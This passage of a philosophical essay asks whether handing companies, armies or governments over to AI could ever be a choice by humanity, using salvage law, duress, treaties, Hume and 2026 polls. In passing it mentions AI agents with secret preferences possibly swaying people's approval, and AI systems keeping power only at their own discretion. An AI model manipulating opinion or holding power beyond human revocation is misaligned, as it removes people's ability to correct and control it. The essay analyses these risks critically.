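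The buyers argued that everyone was better off with the sale than if the whole cargo had been lost. The court rejected this argument because it would justify every sale to a rescuer, however low the price. A developer could likewise argue that a desperate board was better off putting AI in charge than going bankrupt. That may be true, but it would be equally true if the developer had also demanded half the company.

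The court still awarded the rescuers half the value of the oil at the first safe port, plus ordinary freight charges for carrying the owners' half more than 20,000 miles to New York. The rescuers had complained that they could have filled their holds by whaling instead. But the season was nearly over and the whales were retreating north, so the judges thought a guaranteed half was fair compensation for a catch the rescuers might not have made.

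An English court similarly reduced a price agreed under pressure in *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903). Two ships were sheltering in a harbour when one dragged her anchors and came dangerously close to the other. The master of a tug offered to help for "£1,000 or no rope". The captain agreed, but the court set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200. The tug's master had not caused the danger and had no obligation to be there.

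Courts do not set aside a salvage agreement merely because the price is high. In *Blackburn v. The Wellington* (1891), the judge thought the agreed sum "undoubtedly too large", but enforced it because the captain could have summoned a tug from the Columbia River instead. In *Connolly v. The Steamship Dracona* (1896), the Exchequer Court of Canada likewise presumed the agreement valid and would set it aside only if the rescuer had used the ship's distress to make an extortionate demand.

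*Spreckels v. The Jessomene* (1891) shows how a rescuer's own account can count against the bargain. A tug's captain refused to help a ship for less than $12,000 and threatened to leave. The tug's side told the court that the ship had been in danger of breaking her chains and striking the rocks, which would almost certainly have killed everyone aboard. This made the rescue sound valuable, but the court pointed out that if it was true, the ship's captain had agreed under compulsion and was not bound by his promise. A developer that tells customers they will be bankrupt within a year without its system takes a similar risk, because the more accurate that warning is, the weaker the developer's claim that they could have refused.

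### Causing a plight and exploiting it

Philosophers also disagree about this difference. According to Kiener, David Zimmerman thinks an offer can be coercive if the person making it also prevents the other from being better off, as when an employer offers someone a badly paid job while stopping them from looking for work elsewhere. Joel Feinberg did not think the person making the offer had to prevent anything. He imagined a rich man who will pay for a poor woman's child to have life-saving treatment only if she sleeps with him. Feinberg thought this offer was coercive even though the man had nothing to do with the child's illness or the woman's poverty.

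Lord Burrows's first condition, that the stronger party made the other vulnerable, resembles Zimmerman's view. Salvage law is closer to Feinberg's view and further from Nozick's. By Nozick's test, the *Richmond*'s captain sold voluntarily unless the other whalers had a duty to help him on better terms. The U.S. Supreme Court did call rescue a "public duty", though the buyers' lawyer argued that the duty was to save lives, not cargo.

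Courts give more help to people in trouble at sea than on land, and the reason is not obvious. Lennox-King notes that lawyers have said little about how the two sets of rules fit together. A lack of competitors can't fully explain the difference, because Times Travel also had only one airline to deal with. One reason may be that a captain has hours to decide and people may drown while he haggles. Another is that salvage judges can replace a price they reject with a fair one. If a judge had cancelled Times Travel's agreement, the airline would still have been free to stop supplying tickets.

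The U.S. Supreme Court also had a practical reason for the rule. It thought commerce would do better if rescuers relied on courts to reward them generously, and its award was large enough that the next whaler to find a wreck would still have reason to stop. Modern salvors often use a standard contract called Lloyd's Open Form, which lets an arbitrator settle the price after the rescue. A frightened board and the AI system's developer could similarly agree that the system would start work at once and that an arbitrator would decide after the emergency what the developer had earned and which powers the board should get back.

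The analogy's reach depends on how desperate the board is. Most ordinary firms in 2026 could still refuse AI or choose between suppliers, so they resemble the captain of the *Wellington*. Z, the last company in its market with human managers, would resemble the captain of the *Richmond* if it had only weeks left and only one developer could save it. If that developer asked for a fair fee, the bargain would be sound. If it also insisted on permanent control that the rescue did not require, a court that followed the salvage cases would probably allow the fee but not the control. But salvage law protects ships and cargo, and no court has to extend it to a company's board. Lord Hodge also said that English contract law has no general rule against unequal bargaining power.

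### Treaties

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, covers two kinds of coercion. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained through acts or threats against the state's representative. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. Nazi leaders used both kinds of coercion in March 1939, when they kept the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, in Berlin through the night and threatened to bomb Prague until he signed a document placing his country under German control.

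These rules are stricter than the law of duress between companies. Lau could have lost his right to object just by waiting, and a state that discovers a fraud can lose its right in the same way. But a state that signed under an unlawful threat of force can still object after complying for years, perhaps because the same threat may also keep it from objecting.

Neither article mentions economic pressure. At the conference that wrote the convention, nineteen states, most of them developing countries, proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Opponents thought the phrase too vague and feared that governments would use it to escape treaties they no longer liked. The fear was reasonable, because weaker states sign many treaties when they need trade, loans or protection from a stronger one, but it also suited the stronger states' interests. The sponsors did not press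 their amendment to a vote. The conference instead adopted a separate declaration that condemns the use of military, political or economic pressure to coerce a state into a treaty, but does not make any treaty void.

English judges have made a similar distinction in a contract dispute between two states. Ukraine issued $3 billion of bonds in 2013 and later refused to repay them. It said that Russia, on whose behalf the bondholders' trustee was suing, had forced it into the deal through economic pressure and threats of violence. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court treated the two kinds of pressure differently. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* explains that the court sent the case to trial but limited Ukraine's claim of duress to the alleged threats of force. If Ukraine proved the threats, the trustee would have to prove that they had not contributed to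 Ukraine's decision, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine*. Times Travel, by contrast, complained of economic pressure and had to prove its own case.

American criminal law also treats financial pressure differently from violence. Wright (2022), in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, reports that a court may shorten a federal sentence because the defendant acted under a threat to property, but not because of financial hardship, however severe. Wright sees no obvious explanation for this. He thinks the concept of coercion is unclear in every field of law and that the law would do better without the word. His view is a reason to doubt that any of these rulings shows what coercion is.

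When a state puts AI in command of its forces, whether it was pressured by force or by other means matters more than how frightened it was. A treaty accepting an AI commander would be void if a neighbour got the state to sign it by threatening to invade, but a supply treaty signed with a friendly country out of fear of that neighbour's army would almost certainly be valid. Finland joined NATO in 2023 largely out of fear of Russia, and its membership is just as binding. Like Goodguy's fear when he hired a bodyguard, Finland's fear came from somebody outside the agreement. If two rivals hand over their armies without signing anything, Articles 51 and 52 don't apply because there is no treaty.

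### What a court could undo

Courts have reasons to uphold agreements that are unrelated to whether the parties were willing. The Privy Council worried that if judges could cancel a contract whenever one side had used a strong position unfairly, nobody would know which contracts were safe. Lau's complaint shows the danger, since he found the guarantee intolerable only once it became expensive. If a board could cancel its handover to AI after a bad year and keep it after a good one, it could gain from the deal without risking a loss, and developers would charge more or refuse to sell.

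Undoing an agreement also requires a plaintiff, a defendant, and something the court can return. The *Richmond*'s owners had not been in the Arctic, and their captain's agreement did not stop them from recovering half the value of their oil years later. Shareholders who never approved a handover to AI might bring a similar claim. Employees and members of the public would find it harder, because they own nothing that the board signed away. Control of a company is also harder to return than oil, which is easy to divide, and a court order will do no good if the AI system or its owners can ignore it.

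A ruling that a handover was legally binding would not settle whether it was morally valid. Judges already rely on moral views to decide which pressure is illegitimate. Mondaq's *Lawful Act Economic Duress* quotes Lord Hodge, who traces the rule to conduct that earlier courts had judged "morally reprehensible". A successionist who cited such a ruling as proof that nobody had wronged the board would be relying on the judges' moral opinion, or perhaps only on their wish to keep contracts predictable. The judge in the *Wellington* case thought the price was too high but still made the ship's owners pay it.

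## Whether many separate choices amount to a choice by humanity

Suppose nobody threatened anyone, every board and government had good alternatives, and each handed control to AI because it preferred to. A successionist could then say that every decision-maker chose the handover. They would need a further argument to say that humanity chose it, because people can each choose their own part of an outcome that none of them considered.

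### Choosing separately and choosing together

Imagine a town whose residents start buying shoes and books online because it is cheaper and saves a trip. Ten years later, the last shop on the high street closes. Every purchase was voluntary, but no resident decided between a town with shops and a town without them. Each decided only where to buy things like a pair of shoes, and no single purchase affects whether a shop survives. We can't tell from their purchases whether, if the mayor had asked them to choose between the two towns, they would have agreed to pay a little more to keep the shops or been glad to see them go.

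People can act separately and still choose together. Those who join a boycott each stay away from the shop on their own, but they share an aim and expect others to join them. Handing control to AI could be a joint choice of this kind or a set of separate ones. If governments debated whether AI should run society, agreed that it should, and each carried out its part, they would have made one decision together. But if each company's board thinks only about its own research department, each makes a separate decision.

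Even a series of votes may not produce a choice about the whole. Suppose three ministers vote on whether AI should run their country's companies, army and courts. Each is happy to hand over two of these but wants people to keep the third as a check. Each would also rather hand over nothing than hand over all three.

| | Companies | Army | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maria** | AI | AI | People |
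| **Tom** | People | AI | AI |
| **Ines** | AI | People | AI |
| **Result** | AI, 2–1 | AI, 2–1 | AI, 2–1 |

All three motions pass, so AI runs everything, which every minister thinks is worse than handing over nothing. If they had voted once between handing over everything and nothing, they would have unanimously rejected the handover. Ministers who foresaw this could vote differently, but only if they first considered the three motions together.

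### What a choice by humanity would require

A collective choice needs a body that can make it. Sutton's premise that no authority speaks for humanity is therefore a problem for anyone who says humanity could choose. Still, governments have sometimes come close to deciding together. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. They intended the overall result, since the treaty's purpose was to protect the ozone layer.

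The group must also be able to refuse. Countries could stay out of the Montreal Protocol, although it restricted trade in these chemicals with those that did. In a race to adopt AI, each company may be able to refuse alone while nobody can arrange for all of them to refuse together. Similarly, drivers who all leave at 8 a.m. don't choose the resulting traffic jam, even if each was free to leave at 6.

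Finally, whoever decides needs authority over the people affected. David Hume's 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract* attacks the idea that governments rest on the consent of the people. His opponents admired the Revolution of 1688, which put William and Mary on the English throne, but Hume points out that a majority of seven hundred people decided the matter for nearly ten million. He doesn't doubt that most of them accepted the result willingly, but he asks whether the matter was "left, in the least, to their choice".

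The seven hundred could at least claim to represent the country, whereas the directors of a few AI companies represent their shareholders. A peaceful transfer of control would not show that humanity chose it, either. Hume notes that a nation can acquire a foreign ruler peacefully, through a royal marriage or a will, but he thinks this does the people little honour because their rulers dispose of them "like a dowry or a legacy".

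### Claims that a company cannot waive

Suppose the owner of a ground-floor flat lets a builder knock down a wall that holds up the flat above. Her permission is valid for her own flat, but the builder still owes the upstairs neighbour a duty not to bring down her floor, and only the neighbour or somebody she has authorised can waive that duty. In the same way, a board can permit an AI system to run the company's research, but it can't waive the claims of people outside the company whom the system might endanger.

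This argument doesn't give everyone a veto over everything that affects them. The owner needs nobody's permission to paint her walls an ugly colour, or to open a café that takes customers from the one next door, because her neighbours have no claim against either. Most decisions to use AI are probably like this. To show that a handover wrongs outsiders, someone has to identify something it takes from them that they had a right to keep. Exposing them to a serious risk of death is a clear case, and so is taking away their vote. A slow decline in how much their work and spending matter to the economy is harder to classify, since nobody has a right to remain economically important.

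Governments have much more authority than companies, because citizens elect them partly to make decisions that bind everyone. But an elected government holds its powers only until the next election, so if it gave them away permanently, it would be giving away something it doesn't own. Hume makes a related objection to the idea of an original contract, which would require the consent of fathers to bind their children "even to the most remote generations".

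No one can ask future generations, and keeping human control would also bind them to something they never chose. Hume imagines people living like silkworms or butterflies, with one whole generation leaving before the next arrives, so that the new generation could choose its own government. Since real people are born and die every hour, he thinks newcomers must mostly conform to the arrangements they find. He wanted stability, and warned that violent innovations were dangerous even for a legislature to attempt. His reasoning would count against a sudden handover today, but it would support AI control once AI had ruled for a few generations. Future generations would be better off with an arrangement they could still change.

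### The man who wakes up at sea

Perhaps people consent to AI control by buying from and working for companies that AI systems run, and by voting for governments that take AI advice. Philosophers before Hume argued similarly that anyone who stays in a country has tacitly agreed to its government.

Hume answers that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. We might as well claim that a man on a ship consents to the captain's rule by staying on board, though others carried him there asleep and he "must leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves her". On Olsaretti's definition, this man resembles Daisy in her desert city, but Hume's example also concerns authority. Even if the man would like a sea voyage, his being on the ship doesn't show that he gave the captain any right to command him.

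Unlike this passenger, a designer who buys an AI system today does so knowingly and can stop using it. Hume allows that the truest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its ruler and laws in advance. But the designer has agreed only to use a product, and nobody can yet know what laws an AI government would make. Someone born after a handover is much more like the sleeping man, as is someone whose employer, bank and hospital all adopted AI control while she was busy with other things.

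Hume also says that staying can imply consent only if a person thinks the matter depends on his choice. Many people don't think the future of AI depends on theirs. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job and says, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that very few of the 2,000 American adults surveyed in autumn 2025 thought superhuman AI would never arrive. If people go along with AI because they believe it is coming anyway, we can't infer that they agreed to it. Successionists who say the change is inevitable therefore make it harder to argue that people consented by accepting it.

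Outward acceptance can hide general opposition. Hume describes a usurper whose helpers wish him gone but obey him because none of them knows what the others want. Similarly, every company's board in an assurance game could be reluctant to hand control to AI but mistake the other boards' conduct for enthusiasm.

A successionist might propose setting aside land for communities that want to live without AI. Staying in a society run by AI would then be better evidence of consent, provided those communities were viable. If they couldn't defend themselves or afford medicine, people would have little more choice than a man on a ship who can leave only by jumping into the ocean.

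Hume calls consent "the best and most sacred" foundation a government can have, but thinks it has almost never existed in full, so governments' authority must have some other foundation. In his view, people owe obedience mainly because society could not survive without it. A successionist could borrow this argument and defend AI control as necessary or useful. That defense may succeed, but it would no longer rest on the claim that humanity chose AI control.

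### The aristocrats who became industrialists

Requiring everyone's consent would also have blocked nearly every social change that people now value. Printing and railways spread without the consent of every scribe and coachman. A group may also have no right to the dominance it stands to lose, and it would have been absurd to let slave owners veto abolition.

This reply appears in a discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a blog post warning that people might lose control of an AI economy even if they owned all of it at first. Landowning aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution, yet within one or two centuries they were at best minor players. Owning land did not guarantee them a share of the new wealth from factories and railways, much of which went to newcomers.

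A commenter agrees with nearly all of this but doubts that the outcome would be bad. He argues that aristocrats were individuals rather than a single class with a shared interest in keeping power. Many gained from industrial reforms, some became industrialists, and over time they came to care more about other people's well-being than about their class's dominance. He thinks humans could likewise act as individuals who mostly benefit from AI, come to see sophisticated AI systems as people, and gradually share control with them. He admits that this view is extremely unpopular now but expects it to gain support.

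He is right that a group's loss of relative power need not harm its members. A duke's great-granddaughter who works as a doctor may live better than the duke did, and it would be odd to pity her because her family no longer controls a county. Aristocrats also had no duty to one another to keep the peasants down. If the same is true of humans and AI, humanity did not need to make a collective choice, and it does not matter whether it made one.

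But an individual can gain from his own decision and still lose from everyone's decisions together. Suppose each of 100 landowners can sell a field to a railway. A sale gives the seller a benefit of 10, but every landowner, including the seller, loses influence worth 0.3. Selling therefore leaves a landowner 9.7 better off than not selling, whatever the others do. If all 100 sell, each gains 10 and loses 30, ending up 20 worse off than if nobody had sold. If each sale instead took only 0.05 from every landowner, each would lose 5 in total and end up 5 better off. So the fact that individual aristocrats profited from reform doesn't tell us which case they were in, and the same is true of people who profit from adopting AI.

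The history is also less reassuring than it sounds. One reader of the post replied that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Others answered that most of the nobility has disappeared, and that people notice the surviving royal families more than the others. The post says that aristocrats lost power violently in many countries and peacefully in many others. Someone choosing for her grandchildren would want to know how often each happened.

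The comparison also depends on what the group is giving up. Aristocrats ruled other people who were already there and had claims of their own. The comparison is much weaker while no AI systems have such claims, as is Bentham's Bulldog's argument about extending the vote. Even if many AI systems did have them, the comparison would support sharing power with them rather than giving it all away.

People have also tolerated unplanned changes partly because they could correct them afterwards. Nobody voted on cars before people began driving them, but voters later got speed limits, driving tests and seat belts. The lack of a collective choice at the start mattered less because people could still make one later. The case for asking people first is strongest when a change would hand over the power to make such corrections.

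### What polls can and can't tell us

Most Americans don't seem eager to hand control to AI. At the end of September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent believed humans would keep little or no control over it. In an AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

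Fewer people want to stop AI altogether. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four options for American AI companies. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. A news report, El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, adds that 14 per cent preferred the current pace and 5 per cent wanted to speed up.

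CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults (margin of error 2.5 points) in which Americans preferred slowing AI down to stopping it, partly because of competition with China. El Balad reports that 81 per cent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll put safety ahead of staying in the lead, yet 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China. Many respondents must have held both views, like a board that would prefer restraint but fears its rival. Others reject this reasoning, including Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, who told the AP that the country could do better than to say, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it".

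Americans are only about 4 per cent of humanity, and polls elsewhere may differ. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults in early November 2026. Eighteen per cent called fears that AI could escape human control definitely justified, 41 per cent called them more justified than not, and 31 per cent thought them exaggerated. The similar answers suggest that the worry isn't limited to Americans, though people can fear losing control of AI without opposing a deliberate handover.

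The options a poll offers also affect its results. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 1,007 likely voters, asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, preferred standards by 66 to 21 per cent. A few months later, 58 per cent of Bryson Gillette's respondents opposed companies building superintelligence. Both results could be accurate, because someone can oppose building superintelligence and still prefer strict rules to a ban. Opinion may also have changed after the July attack on Hugging Face. The AI Policy Institute argues for AI regulation, and the Future of Life Institute has campaigned to halt work on superintelligence, so the wording of their questions deserves scrutiny.

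Even if the numbers were reversed, a poll would not be consent. Someone who answers a pollster gives an opinion but doesn't release anyone from a duty, and she would probably think harder if her answer could put an AI system in charge of her country. The 1,000 respondents have no authority to decide for everyone else, and they have even less claim to represent the country than Hume's seven hundred had. No majority can waive an individual's right not to face a serious risk of death, even by voting.

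Polls are more useful for rebutting a claim that people are willing, because that claim is hard to maintain when most of them say they object. Polls about AI safety and the pace of AI development don't directly measure support for replacing humans, but they make it difficult to claim that the public is already choosing AI as humanity's successor.

### Approving afterwards

People might come to like AI control once they have it. In ordinary law, later approval can sometimes validate an unauthorised act. If an employee buys a van for her company without permission, the company can approve the purchase afterwards, which makes it the company's own. The owners of the *Richmond*'s oil could also have approved their captain's sale, but they sued. Such approval counts only if the person giving it knows the important facts and is able to refuse.

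Hume describes approval that meets neither condition very well. When a new government takes power, he says, people obey from fear and necessity. They gradually get used to the new rulers and come to regard a family they once considered usurpers as their lawful princes. They then consent willingly, but only because they think long possession has given the ruler a title that doesn't depend on their consent. Such approval results from the ruler's success. It can make life under the ruler more peaceful, but it doesn't show that anyone agreed to the takeover.

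The people who approve of a handover may also be different from those who lived through it. Someone born thirty years later can judge that her own life is good, but neither she nor her grandmother can consent for the other. Her approval might be a reason to continue with AI control, but it would not weaken her grandmother's complaint.

AI systems could also influence the approval, as the agents with secret preferences may have done in the trial that Pistillo and colleagues describe. If the systems in charge also wrote the news and taught children, widespread support for them would be weak evidence that they deserved it. They wouldn't need to deceive anyone, since people form many opinions from whatever information is easiest to find.

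In the discussion of aristocrats, one reader called the proposal to widen our moral circle a complete surrender to whoever takes over. The reader asked its author, "can I have all your stuff?", since he might not mind if he gave the reader a large enough place in his moral circle. Another reader agreed that a takeover becomes desirable by definition if people change themselves to value whoever controls the future, but asked why they shouldn't then change themselves to be happy with anything. These replies are a little unfair, because people often come to value others for good reasons, as many did when they stopped treating foreigners as inferior. The important question is whether people would have changed their minds if they had been free to choose otherwise.

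Later approval, such as a board's decision to hand over control again once the competitive pressure has ended, is most convincing when people could still refuse. It would permit what happens from then on, but it wouldn't mean people had chosen the first handover. Those who approved might still reasonably decide not to pursue the matter.

### Whether people could take control back

By the time a recipient returns control, people may no longer be able to use it. Suppose a company has 100 people who know how to run its research and needs at least 50 to manage without AI. After the handover, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and the company trains nobody to replace them. It has 53 after six years and 48 after seven. The board loses the ability to take back control during the seventh year, although nobody in the company decided to give up that ability.

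In an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll from October 2026, 62 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The poll shows what people fear, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost this ability yet.

People who write about AI safety have discussed whether AI systems might return decisions to humans. Aligned systems might do so if they concluded that the handover was a mistake by human standards, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it. They might also do so after finishing a limited task, such as ending a dangerous race, or if they found that they couldn't take the next step safely. Even a system with the wrong goals could be honest enough to admit it and step aside. One writer thought such a return likely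 enough that people shouldn't dismantle their decision-making institutions in the meantime.

Another participant replied that keeping the institutions isn't enough, because they can formally survive after their members have lost the skill to run them. People who only review an AI system's proposals don't practise coming up with their own, making decisions under pressure and seeing them through. AI may also take over the hardest decisions first, and people learned good judgment from making those. If the AI performs well, nobody notices the decline. This argument is plausible, but the effect hasn't been measured. To keep these skills, companies and governments could regularly run important work without AI, as hospitals practise for power cuts.

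Competition makes that remedy hard to keep up. A company that pays people to practise skills it rarely uses has higher costs than a rival that has laid off such staff. The pressure that led to the handover can therefore remove the means of reversing it. A rule that made every company keep these staff would solve this, but it would need the same coordination that was missing in the first place.

Relying on the AI systems' goodwill to return control is also different from being able to take it back. If the systems return power only when they judge it best, they still have the final say, and whether they keep power does not depend on people's approval.

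In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it expects to give AI systems more freedom to act as it comes to trust them, but treats giving them high-stakes power that nobody can revoke as a much larger step. It urges extreme caution and wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible. It also recognises that people might make them by accident, which is the right worry about the company with 48 researchers, whose board never voted to make anything permanent. But "wherever possible" would let a company say that competition has made restraint impossible, and Anthropic has already weakened one promise partly for that reason.

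An alternative is to let AI's authority expire on a fixed date unless people renew it. Britain has a similar rule for its armed forces. After the Revolution of 1688, England's Bill of Rights forbade the crown to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and the law that governs Britain's armed forces still lapses unless Parliament passes a new act every five years. Such a rule gives the decision to a body that can make it, and the authority ends if that body does nothing. But Parliament always renews the law because it can hardly imagine doing without an army. A legislature that depended on AI to run power stations and hospitals would probably renew AI's authority too, whatever its members thought of the arrangement.
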